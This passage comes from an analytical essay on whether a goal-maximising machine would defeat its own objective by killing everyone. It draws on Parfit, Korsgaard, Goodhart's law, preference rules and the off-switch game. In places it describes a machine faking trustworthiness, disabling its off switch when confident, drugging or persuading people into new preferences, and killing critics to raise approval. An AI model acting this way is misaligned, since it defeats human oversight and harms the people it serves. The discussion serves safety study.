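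Now suppose that the machine is conscious and takes great delight in every joule it stores. Its future contains a valuer, a great deal of pleasure, and energy valued for its own sake. Hedonists and simple subjectivists would both have to say that this future has value. Yet the machine has killed everyone, and it can accept that its objective depends on valuers without having any reason to regret the killing.

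## When pursuing an aim defeats it

An aim is self-defeating in the strict sense when those who pursue it achieve less of it as a result. People often use the term more loosely, for an aim that is only foolish or leads to disaster. A machine that delights in its joules after killing everyone has done something terrible, but step three of the argument from valuers is the separate claim that the machine has defeated its own objective.

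### Parfit's kinds of self-defeat

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the most careful account of this idea. He applied it to theories that give people aims, such as the Self-interest Theory, on which each person's one supremely rational aim is that their own life go as well as possible for them. A theory is directly self-defeating if people do worse by their own aims because they succeed in doing what it recommends. It is indirectly self-defeating if the harm comes from trying to follow the theory or from being disposed to follow it, as Adams (1989) restates the distinction in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*. Both kinds of self-defeat can be individual, when one person's adherence frustrates that person's aims, or collective, when everyone's adherence frustrates everyone's aims.

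Parfit's example of indirect individual self-defeat is a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver for miles would take him home for a large reward, payable on arrival. But the man never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He also lies badly, so the driver can tell he would break a promise to pay and leaves him there. The man is stranded because of the kind of person he is, even though he made no mistake in anything he did.

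Parfit illustrates indirect collective self-defeat with consequentialism, the view that the ultimate moral aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible. If everyone became a "pure do-gooder" who always tried to achieve this, people would seldom act on their love for particular friends and children or on their absorption in their work. Most happiness comes from acting on desires like these, so people would probably be much less happy.

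The Prisoner's Dilemma is an example of direct collective self-defeat. The police question two prisoners separately about a joint crime. If both stay silent, each gets two years, and if both confess, each gets ten. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve. Whatever the other does, each prisoner saves himself two years by confessing, so both confess. Both have successfully followed the Self-interest Theory, but they serve ten years each instead of the two they would have served if both had stayed silent.

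Parfit argues that the Self-interest Theory can't be directly self-defeating for one person alone, because it gives her the same aim throughout her life. If her acts together make her life go as well as possible, each act succeeds by the theory's standard. So a lifetime of such successes can't be certain to leave her worse off.

The same reasoning applies to a lone machine that always aims to control as much energy as possible. Succeeding at this aim can't leave it with less energy. If it kills everyone and ends up with more energy than any other plan would have given it, it has not defeated its aim, directly or indirectly.

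Such a machine's objective could still be indirectly self-defeating. Suppose its engineers can read its objective while they can still switch it off. Like the driver in the desert, they will see that they can't trust it, so they will switch it off and it will end up with no energy. It would have done better if it were reliably disposed to spare them. But Parfit points out that someone who can deceive others may do better still by only seeming trustworthy, and a machine could hide its plans. As with the wager about possible observers, this motive for restraint doesn't depend on valuers and would last only while others could act against the machine.

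Parfit sets aside failures caused by a person's own poor judgment, which he doesn't count against the Self-interest Theory. For example, a thief who steals whenever he thinks he won't get caught may often be wrong and go to prison.

### Why indirect self-defeat refutes nothing

Parfit denies that a theory fails in its own terms when it is only indirectly self-defeating. The stranded man suffers because he never acts against his interests, but the Self-interest Theory recommends whatever disposition would be best for him, so he should change and become trustworthy if he can. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor who can't be blamed when a patient refuses his advice to move to a healthier climate and then dies.

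Parfit describes a case in which, on any plausible theory of rationality, it would be rational to make oneself irrational. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe, and will probably kill them all even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. He begs the robber to go ahead and shoot, and threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug was rational, although what he does while insane is irrational.

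A theory might even imply that nobody should believe it, which Parfit calls being self-effacing. Suppose lie detectors become so good that nobody can deceive anyone. People might then all do better if they sincerely believed that it was rational to keep promises even at their own expense. Believers in the Self-interest Theory would have reason to hire hypnotists to give them this belief and make them forget being hypnotised. Afterwards nobody would accept the theory, but everybody's life would go better, so the theory would have succeeded by its own standard. In the same way, an energy maximiser might rewrite itself to pursue something else if it expected the rewritten machine to collect more energy.

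Some people may be unable to change their dispositions or beliefs. Parfit imagines that Satan causes belief in the best theory, whichever it is, to have bad effects by that theory's own standard. This would be depressing, but it wouldn't show that the theory was wrong.

*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) opposes Parfit's view that a moral theory of this kind need not be flawed. Parfit concedes that the answer may depend on what morality is. If people construct morality together, an acceptable theory may have to be one that everybody could openly acknowledge, and a self-effacing theory would fail that condition. The dispute matters less for machines, because an objective is not a theory and can't be true or false. If a machine saw that its disposition made it lose energy, it would have a reason to change the disposition, but no reason to think that energy was the wrong thing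 to want.

### Pleasure, spontaneity and promises

The oldest example of a self-defeating aim is pleasure. John Stuart Mill, who suffered a severe depression in his early twenties, concluded that happy people focus on something other than happiness, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism*. Parfit gives the example of Kate, a hedonist whose strongest desire is to write good books. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses, exhausted and depressed. If she cared less about her books, she would avoid the collapses but find her work boring, which would make her less happy. So Kate is happiest with a desire that sometimes makes her act against her own happiness.

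Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that the pursuit of pleasure is only "practically self-limiting", because a sensible hedonist will put pleasure out of mind for much of the time. He thought this was not very difficult, since people do it whenever they get caught up in a game. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the failure to thinking about pleasure too constantly. It gives incompetence as the most plausible explanation of the paradox, and concludes that no version of the paradox is a convincing objection to the view that pleasure is the only ultimate good in a person's life. If incompetence is the explanation, most disappointed pleasure-seekers are like the thief who misjudged his chances, though Kate isn't, because she understands her situation perfectly well.

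None of this applies to energy. A solar panel produces just as much electricity when its owner is thinking about electricity. At most, a machine could waste energy calculating how to get more, and it could fix this by calculating less.

The philosopher Jon Elster described a more extreme problem in *States that are essentially by-products*, a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). Some mental and social states can come about only as by-products of things people do for other reasons, because trying to bring them about prevents them. Spontaneity is one of his examples, since someone who tries to be spontaneous at a party is not acting spontaneously. Pleasure is easier to get by aiming at it. A person who jumps into a cold pool on a hot day for pleasure usually enjoys it. Aiming at energy doesn't interfere with getting it at all, as when people build power stations to produce electricity.

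Kant's example of the false promise seems more helpful to the argument from valuers, because pursuing the aim destroys something the aim relies on. A man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. Kant asks whether the man could will that everyone in his position do the same. If they all did, nobody would believe such promises, and people would laugh at anyone who made one.

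Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, compares three readings of the contradiction Kant saw here. It might be logical, because if everyone made false promises of this kind, there would be no such promises to make. It might be teleological, because false promises work against the natural purpose of promising. Korsgaard prefers a practical reading. The man wants to use a promise to get money, but he also has to will a world in which a promise wouldn't get him any. This contradiction would remain even if the practice of promising survived, because his method would still stop working.

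Korsgaard's reading also answers an old objection to Kant. If everyone helped the poor, there would eventually be no poor people left to help, so it may seem that nobody could will this either. She replies that the purpose of helping the poor is to relieve them, and a world without poverty achieves that purpose better. So, depending on what an aim is, it can still be achieved when there is no longer anyone of the kind it concerned.

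Korsgaard distinguishes conventional actions, such as promising, from natural actions, such as killing. Promises exist only while people generally follow the rules of promising. Killing depends only on the laws of nature, so no amount of killing will make it impossible. By this test, storing energy is a natural action and buying things with money is a conventional one. The false promise is therefore a fair parallel for a machine that maximises purchasing power and kills everyone who would have accepted its money, but a poor one for the machine that encloses the Sun.

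Even for money, the parallel is inexact. A single liar in an honest town gets his loan, and people go on believing promises. His method would fail only if everyone lied as he does, which is what Kant asks him to imagine. Korsgaard aims to show that he acts unfairly, not to predict that he will fail. The machine, however, can defeat its aim in the actual world, because it can abolish money by itself.

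Korsgaard does find a practical contradiction in some natural actions. Suppose a woman murders a rival to get a job. Wanting a job partly means wanting to be secure in it, but if everyone got jobs this way, someone would soon murder her for hers. Likewise, if every machine killed to get energy, no machine could be sure of keeping its store. But this gives a machine a reason not to kill only if others are strong enough to threaten it.

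### Dividing 100 units

A small calculation shows what an optimiser would do under different kinds of dependence. Suppose a machine has 100 units of energy to divide between keeping people alive, at one unit each, and output, meaning energy that it adds to its store. If it keeps $n$ people, its output is $100-n$. Its utility function might count output alone ($U_1$), count output only while someone exists to value it ($U_2$), or multiply output by the number of people ($U_3$):

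$$U_1=100-n \qquad U_2=\begin{cases}100-n & \text{if } n\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } n=0\end{cases} \qquad U_3=n(100-n)$$

| People kept | Output alone ($U_1$) | Output, if anyone exists ($U_2$) | Output times people ($U_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **100** | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 99 | **99** | 99 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | **2,500** |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 |

The machine that counts only output keeps nobody and scores 100. The machine whose output counts only while someone exists keeps one person and scores 99. The third machine scores $n(100-n)$ if it keeps $n$ people. This equals $2{,}500-(n-50)^2$, so it keeps 50 people and gets the highest possible score, 2,500.

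None of these machines defeats itself. If the function includes the dependence on people, the machine treats it like any other fact about how to score well, and adds people until one more would lower its score. It doesn't need to understand what energy is for. If the function leaves the dependence out, the machine removes everyone and gets the best score available. Step two of the argument from valuers is therefore false for the machines that count people in some way, because pursuing the objective doesn't remove everyone. Step three is false for the machine that counts only output, because removing everyone doesn't defeat the objective.

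People who hope that a machine will spare humanity should find the middle column especially worrying. It represents their first premise quite faithfully, since energy has no value in an empty world, but it protects only one person.

The product in the last column does much better, but it rewards the number of people, not how well they live. If the machine found that it could keep a person alive on half a unit, its score would become $n(100-n/2)$. It would then keep 100 people on half rations and score 5,000, twice its previous score. It might also alter the people it kept so that they needed less or valued its output more.

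### Goodhart's law

The machine that keeps nobody has still failed badly in the eyes of anyone who wanted the energy for people. Goodhart's law describes failures of this kind. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

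The 100-unit example shows how this can happen. Suppose the designers want to maximise output multiplied by the number of people, but tell the machine to maximise output alone because it is easier to measure. At first the machine keeps 90 people, so output is 10 and the result is worth 900 to the designers. As it moves units from people to output, both output and worth rise, until it keeps 50 people and the result is worth 2,500. Anyone watching up to this point would conclude that output was an excellent measure. But as the machine keeps moving units, the worth falls, returning to 900 when output reaches 90 and dropping to zero when output reaches 100 and no people are left.

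The designers' pursuit of their aim has defeated it because they wrote it down wrongly, but the machine has not defeated its own aim. Sidgwick noticed that people make a similar mistake with themselves. They lose sight of their original goal, come to treat the means as the end, and eventually sacrifice the goal to the means. A miser who starves to save money has done this, and so have the designers, who asked for energy without specifying that it was for people.

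Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that some gap between what developers want and what a trained system does is unavoidable. Developers can't fully translate their wishes into a formal objective. Training also doesn't produce a system that perfectly satisfies the objective they did write, because data, computing power and the model are limited. For example, a program trained to recognise insects may learn to look for leaves instead, because most of its training pictures showed insects on leaves. It will then fail when an insect appears somewhere unusual.

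Maier and colleagues think that strong optimisation will, by default, probably reach a point where higher scores mean worse results for the developers. They add that nobody can locate this point in advance, and conclude that there should be a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems.

The turning point in the example is easy to find only because the designers' wishes are written as a formula. But how soon a measure goes wrong depends on the kind of gap between it and what the designers want. If they had wanted output to count as long as anyone was alive, raising output would have served them perfectly as the population fell from 99 people to one. The entire loss would have come when the machine removed the last person, and the long record of good results before then would not have shown that it was coming.

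### Uncertain, short-sighted and competing machines

So far the machine has known exactly what would happen, looked as far ahead as its objective required and had no rivals. Dropping any of these assumptions could reveal a way for the machine to defeat itself.

Suppose first that the machine whose output counts only while someone exists isn't sure that the people it keeps will survive. If each of them has an independent chance $p$ of dying before the machine's output is counted, its expected score is

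$$(100-n)(1-p^n)$$

If each person has a one in ten chance of dying, keeping two people gives the highest expected score, about 97, compared with about 89 for keeping only one. If the chance is even, the best number is six. Uncertainty therefore gives the machine a reason to keep a few extra people.

If all six happen to die, the machine scores zero, but this is bad luck. Parfit argues similarly that a doctor who prescribes the treatment that the evidence best supports has chosen rationally, even if it harms the patient. But if the machine wrongly believes that people never die, it fails by its own measure, like the thief who thought he wouldn't get caught. It will keep one person and expect a score of 99, when its real expectation is 49.5.

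Short-sightedness is harder to classify. Suppose a machine owns a forest that would yield 100 units of energy if burned today. Any part left standing will double its yield by next year, the last year considered. A machine that counts both years equally waits and gets 200 units. One that counts only the current year burns everything now and gets 100, but this doesn't defeat its aim, because next year's energy was never part of its objective. Burning everything now also serves the machine's objective if it values next year's units at less than half of this year's, since 200 of them are then worth less to it than 100 now. But if it values both years equally and plans only for the current one, burning everything is an error that defeats its aim. Such a machine might also defeat its aim by killing the engineers it will need next year to repair its collectors.

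Competition, unlike the other two cases, can produce self-defeat even when no one makes an error and the measure matches what the designers wanted. Suppose two machines have 100 units each. Each person a machine keeps uses one unit, and the remaining units are its output. Each machine's score is its own output times the total number of people alive. If each keeps 50 people, each scores 5,000. But either could then cut its number to 25 and score 5,625, while the other's score would fall to 3,750. If both keep adjusting, they can settle at 33 people each, where neither can gain by changing its number alone. Each then scores 4,422, which is less than the 5,000 it would have scored if both had kept 50 people.

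This is direct collective self-defeat, like Parfit's example of fishermen who overfish the sea. It also counts against step four, because foresight doesn't prevent it. Both machines can work out in advance that they will end up with 66 people instead of 100, but each still does worse if it alone keeps 50.

The machines might escape this dilemma if they could make binding agreements, or if they expected to deal with each other many times. Parfit doubts that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was a true Prisoner's Dilemma, because the two sides dealt with each other repeatedly and restraint by one might have led to restraint by the other. The problem would also vanish if the machines shared a single aim, such as maximizing their combined output times the number of people. Parfit shows that when a theory gives everyone the same aims, they can't be certain to achieve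 those aims less well by all following it successfully. Two machines that each counted only their own output would have no such problem over people, because each would do best by keeping nobody, whatever the other did.

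## Objectives defined by people's preferences

A designer who doesn't want a machine to remove everyone can include people in its objective, most obviously by having it satisfy their preferences. One way of counting preferences can still give a perfect score to a world without people, even though the objective seems bound to depend on valuers because every preference has to be somebody's. Another way can reward the machine for changing what people want.

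### Valuing the rainforest or valuing getting what one wants

Preference utilitarians think people should bring about whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, debate what is good on this view. Suppose people want a rainforest to survive for its own sake, and it does. On the satisfaction reading, which Österberg defends, the good thing is that people got what they wanted. On the object reading, which Rabinowicz defends, the good thing is the rainforest's survival, and it is good because people want it.

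Often the choice of reading makes no practical difference. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden, 2018) uses the example of Ronnie, who wants to dance at a party. If he dances, both readings can count him as better off by the same amount. The dancing is what is good for him on the object reading, while on the satisfaction reading it is the combination of dancing and wanting to dance.

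The difference matters when people might have had other preferences. As van Roojen (1996) explains, on the satisfaction reading, people in an imagined situation should get what they would want there, while on Rabinowicz's version of the object reading, what should happen there is what people in the actual world want for that situation. Rabinowicz applies this to the rainforest in *Värde grundat på preferens* (1996), a short Swedish version of the debate. If people now want the rainforest to survive even in a situation where nobody cares about it, its survival would be good in that situation too. This is a form of rigidified valuing, like Elliot's. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) point out that people might even prefer, for its own sake, a world with no sentient beings, which would then be valuable on the object reading.

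An objective based on the satisfaction reading depends constitutively on valuers, because without preferences there is nothing to satisfy. An objective based on the object reading needs people only to settle what is worth having. The machine could then, in principle, provide it after they are gone.

Rabinowicz's main argument for the object reading is that it fits what people care about. Someone who studies relativity out of curiosity wants to understand it, and need not also want to have a satisfied preference. He adds a point from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler that if people wanted only to have their preferences satisfied, they would have no preferences to satisfy. The satisfaction reading therefore relies on people caring about physics and rainforests, but implies that these things are worth nothing in themselves.

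McNaughton and Garrard reply that the object reading isn't utilitarian. Utilitarians value people's welfare, whereas on the object reading people's preferences determine which things are good, and welfare need not be one of them. Rabinowicz recommends taking on other people's preferences as one's own, but only those of actual people. He admits that he doesn't quite know how to justify leaving out those of merely possible people, except that there are so many of these preferences that they might cancel each other out.

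A designer who doesn't care which reading deserves the name "utilitarian" still has to consider that people change their minds. If the list comes from today's preferences and people want something else in fifty years, a machine built on the object reading will keep providing what they used to want.

### Whether a satisfied preference is better than none

A machine built on the satisfaction reading might create new preferences in order to satisfy them. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that this achieves nothing. He assumes that how good a world is depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. On his view, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is no better than no preference. He calls this antifrustrationism.

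One of his examples, which Dietz (2023) quotes in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, is about a woman named Kate. Somebody paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Her wish is satisfied, but it's hard to believe that anyone has done her a favour. In a similar example of Parfit's, an injection makes a woman wake every morning with a strong desire for more of a drug, and she can satisfy that desire immediately.

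If satisfied preferences add nothing to a world's score and frustrated ones lower it, the best possible score is zero, and an empty world achieves it. A machine that scored worlds this way would rank the empty world above a world of a billion contented people if even one of them had a frustrated preference.

Some people will take this as proof that antifrustrationism is false, and Dietz discusses less drastic reasons for doubting it. Introducing a friend to a hobby she comes to love seems to benefit her, even though she had no wish for it before. If giving someone a new frustrated preference harms her, it would be odd if giving her a new satisfied one didn't benefit her. The red tree may also be a misleading example, because it is hard to imagine caring about it. If the pill gave Kate a lifelong love of birds and she lived beside a marsh, giving it to her would seem more like a favour.

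Dietz also considers what each view implies about death. People usually say death is bad because of what the person misses. If forming a new preference and having it satisfied doesn't benefit anyone, a person who dies misses only what she already wanted. But newborn babies, carefree teenagers and heartbroken lovers may want nothing in particular from the distant future, and their deaths still seem to deprive them of a great deal.

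### The forest that ten people want to keep

Zinke notes in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that one can satisfy a preference by changing either the facts or the preference so that they match. A machine that only has to avoid frustrating people's preferences can also do so by removing the people.

Suppose that ten people, the only ones in the world, want a forest kept. An optimiser can keep the forest. It can fell the forest and give the people a drug that makes them want it gone. Or it can kill them painlessly and then fell the forest. For now, assume that each person has only this preference, that the preferences are equally strong, and that the drug always works and has no other effects.

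The optimiser might follow any of three rules. Under total satisfaction, it maximises the number of satisfied preferences that people hold once it has finished. Under least frustration, it minimises the number of frustrated preferences they hold at that point. Under fidelity to present preferences, it makes the final world fulfil as many as possible of the preferences people held before it acted, even if nobody still holds them.

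| What the optimiser does | Preferences satisfied (more is better) | Preferences frustrated (fewer is better) | Original preferences fulfilled (more is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the forest | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fells it and changes what people want | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fells it and removes the people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under total satisfaction, killing everyone is the worst option, as the argument from valuers predicts. But drugging the people scores the same as keeping the forest, so any advantage to felling the forest would make drugging them the better option. A stronger drug that left each person with two preferences satisfied by a bare field would score 20, which beats keeping the forest. Replacing the ten people with a thousand new ones who like bare fields would score 1,000. The rule therefore protects the existence of satisfied people, but not these ten people or anything they care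 about.

Least frustration gives a three-way tie, but only because the ten people's preferences are so easy to satisfy. Suppose each of them also wishes that a dead friend were alive. Keeping the forest then leaves ten frustrated preferences, while killing everyone leaves none. Drugging them also leaves none if the drug can cure grief. The more ordinary disappointments people have, the worse keeping them as they are ranks under this rule.

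A supporter of the rule could reply that killing people frustrates their preference to go on living. This helps only if a preference can be frustrated after the person who held it is dead. If it can, and each of the ten people wants to live, wants the forest kept and wants to see a friend but can't, then killing them and felling the forest frustrates 30 preferences. Leaving them and the forest alone frustrates only the ten preferences to see a friend. The revised rule protects people who already exist, but it gives no reason to have children unless somebody already wants there to be children.

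Fidelity is the only one of the three rules that favours keeping the forest in the simple case. But killing the people and keeping the forest would also score 10, because their only preference was about the forest. If each person also wants to live, leaving everything alone scores 20, and killing them while keeping the forest scores 10. Fidelity therefore protects people because they want to live, and gives no direct protection to the newborn baby or the heartbroken lover.

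The rule also has trouble with preferences that somebody else has altered. Dietz imagines a woman who has been hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Getting the book seems to benefit her because she now wants it, even if the hypnosis did her no good. A bystander who knows that the hypnosis is coming also seems to benefit her by ordering the book in advance. If a stranger drugged our ten people before the optimiser could stop him, an optimiser that strictly followed their original preferences would preserve a forest that everybody hated. But if it served the altered preferences instead, it could gain by arranging for a stranger to alter them.

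### Machines that have to learn what people want

In practice, nobody can give a machine a complete list of people's preferences, so *The Off-Switch Game* and related work make the machine learn them as it goes. The general framework is called the assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant interact to optimise a shared reward function. The human knows the function, at least roughly, and the assistant has to learn it. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 as a "hidden-goal" problem, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

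*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple version to analyse whether a machine would let a person switch it off. An ordinary optimiser has a reason not to, because it can't achieve its objective, such as fetching coffee, once it is off. In the game, the machine has a plan that is worth $U$ to the human, but it doesn't know $U$. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off (worth zero), or tell the human its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the uncertainty as if Nature first drew a value for $U$ and showed it only to the human.

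A rational human lets the plan go ahead when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. The expected value of waiting is therefore $E[\max(U,0)]$. Without her, the machine can get $E[U]$ by acting or zero by switching itself off, and it would choose the larger. The value of deferring to her is the difference:

$$\Delta=E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0)$$

Suppose the plan is to thin out the forest. The machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to this being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$. If it defers to her, the expected value is $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$, because she will stop the plan if it is worth −10 to her. Deferring therefore adds $6-2=4$, which is the expected loss she prevents.

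This works because her decision is evidence about $U$. Lightning is equally likely to hit the switch whether the plan is good or bad, so the machine would gain nothing by leaving the switch exposed to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, deferring never does worse than the alternatives, and does strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

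As the machine becomes more confident, deferring becomes less valuable. If the plan is worth +10 with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, the value of deferring is $10(1-p)$. This is 1 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.1 when $p$ is 0.99, and zero when the machine is certain. Asking and not asking then have the same expected value, so a small disadvantage to waiting would be enough to stop the machine from asking.

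Human error makes this worse. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whichever kind of plan it is. Deferring to her is then worth

$$10(1-p-e)$$

so the machine should defer only if she is less likely to be wrong than it would be if it simply went ahead. A human who errs one time in ten is worth consulting when $p$ is 0.6, but not when it is 0.95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and they also find that the machine may stop deferring if it is confident and the human unreliable. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for several models of imperfectly rational people. With such people, the machine leaves its switch alone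 only if it is uncertain about what they want, though uncertainty may not be enough.

A designer could try to keep the machine uncertain about what people want, but a machine that has no idea what they want can't find useful plans to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this problem gets worse when the machine has more plans to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

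If a machine is certain and right about what someone wants, she may lose little when it stops asking and ignores her, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that she may still have information about the world that it lacks. The danger is that a machine can be certain but wrong, and then it has no reason to let anyone correct it.

In the off-switch game, the machine needs people for information, which is a form of causal dependence. That need ends once the machine has enough information, and people may not be its only source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it has other sources, the machine might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide what to do. Constitutive dependence doesn't end this way. A man who knows exactly which flowers his wife likes no longer needs to ask her, but he can't please her after she has died. Similarly, a machine whose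 score is the number of satisfied preferences still needs people who have preferences, however much information it has about them.

But an assistance game doesn't automatically make people constituents of the objective. If the human's reward function depends on the forest but not on her own survival, a machine that has learned the function perfectly has no more reason to keep her alive than it had under the fidelity rule.

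### Preferences that the machine can change

Learning what people want is harder if their preferences may change, and harder still if the machine influences how they change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. When she later asks for fast food, the assistant has to choose between her earlier instruction and her current request. If its objective is her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly.

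Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The machine's actions can change $\theta$. One obvious objective is to add up how the person rates each step at the time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $R_{\theta_t}$ is the rating by the person as they are at step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is what the machine does, and $H$ is the number of steps it plans for.

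In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a machine can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so any machine that maximizes this total over at least three steps will convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with two possible states of mind. If the changed person can be made happier on average than the unchanged one ever could, a machine that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

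Making the machine short-sighted isn't a reliable solution. Clickbait pleases people briefly and then makes them distrust whoever recommended it, so a machine that looks only one step ahead will recommend clickbait that a more far-sighted machine would avoid.

The fidelity rule judges everything by the preferences people start with. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist who wants to remain one, this objective rewards the machine for keeping him that way, and for pulling him back if he changes his mind. The rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he hates it. A machine that follows the young Derek's preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though the older Derek rates every step at −10.

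Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock them in, or make the person unhappy |
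| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people develop better ones |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the machine leaves their natural development alone | May allow the machine to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
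| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | May allow the machine to do nothing at all |

Under ParetoUD, the machine can follow a plan only if the plan is at least as good as the machine doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass this test, it must choose one that no other plan improves on according to some sets without being worse according to others. In the forest case, this rule forbids drugging the ten people and felling the trees, however delighted they would be afterwards, because by their original preferences they would be better off if the machine left them alone.

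None of these objectives was designed with killing in mind, and anyone who extended the model to cover it would have to decide how a dead person rates things. Suppose a dead person's rating is zero at every step. Under real-time reward, the unhappy poet at −10 a step would then score higher dead than alive if the machine could neither cheer him up nor let him give up poetry. ParetoUD would protect him as long as he could come to have preferences that ranked being killed below the machine doing nothing.

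Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single best way to serve someone whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without any theory of how to do it. Their optimism is reasonable for an assistant whose advice users can ignore. It is less reassuring for a very capable optimiser, which would search for the cases where a rule that seems acceptable gives a high score to something awful.

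Some later work has tackled a more practical problem, which is that assistance games are hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* reports that earlier studies used around ten or fewer possible settings of the reward function, in small two-dimensional grids, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its own environment has about $10^{400}$ possible reward functions, too many to check one by one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that such methods perform well in tests but lack a proof that they play optimally, and it proposes learning methods for a class called communication games. Finding the best joint strategy is computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing.

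This progress matters to the off-switch argument in two ways. A machine that has to consider $10^{400}$ possibilities has a lot to learn from people, so it may have reason to defer to them for a long time. But with a better learning method, it would sooner reach the point where it no longer needs to ask. Larger games and proofs of optimal play don't settle whether the machine should serve Alice's original request or her later one.

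### Approval as the objective

Designers can avoid some of these questions by having the machine aim for people's approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback already does something like this. People compare a language model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Carroll and colleagues liken the standard version to their final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after it has had its effect on them. They warn that, without special precautions, training may teach the model to win people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

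What the machine counts as approval determines whether its objective depends on valuers. If it counts recorded ratings, the objective resembles the number in a bank ledger, and the record can keep showing perfect scores after everyone has died. An optimiser that gains control of the record no longer needs anyone's approval, and it has a reason to stop people from taking the record back.

A machine that counts acts of approval has a reason to keep people around, because somebody has to perform those acts. But it also has a reason to make people easy to please, or to pressure them into approving. The outcome also depends on how the designer adds up the approval. Suppose 60 people out of 100 approve of what the machine is doing. If its score is the percentage who approve, killing the 40 critics raises it from 60 to 100. Killing them gains nothing if the score is the number who approve, but the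 machine could still raise that number by winning the critics over by any means available, or by replacing them with people who approve of everything.

A more careful designer might count only the approval people would give if they understood what the machine was doing and were free to refuse. This removes the reward for flattery and threats, but the machine can no longer use a rating as its score. It has to infer what people would say under those conditions, as in an assistance game. Unless the designer also requires that these people exist, the machine could still score well after everyone was dead, by keeping a forest it correctly judged they would have approved of.

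## What fixes the meaning of an agent's goal

A machine might keep tending a forest after everyone has died because it correctly judges that people would have approved. Someone who accepts the argument from valuers could reply that this goal no longer means anything. "Forest" and "approve" are human words, and if their meaning came from the people who used them, it may disappear with those people. If so, a machine that killed everyone would also destroy its own goal, even if it left the forest unharmed.

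The best support for this reply comes from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each word leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things they refer to. He thought that a computer shuffling symbols was in the same position, and asked how its symbols could have a meaning of their own, not one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that if such a computer's symbols have meaning only for human interpreters, they have none once the interpreters are gone.

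However, the machine might behave the same way after the deaths. The reply therefore has to show that the deaths would change the machine's goal, and whether they would depends on what gives a goal its content.

### Words that outlive their speakers

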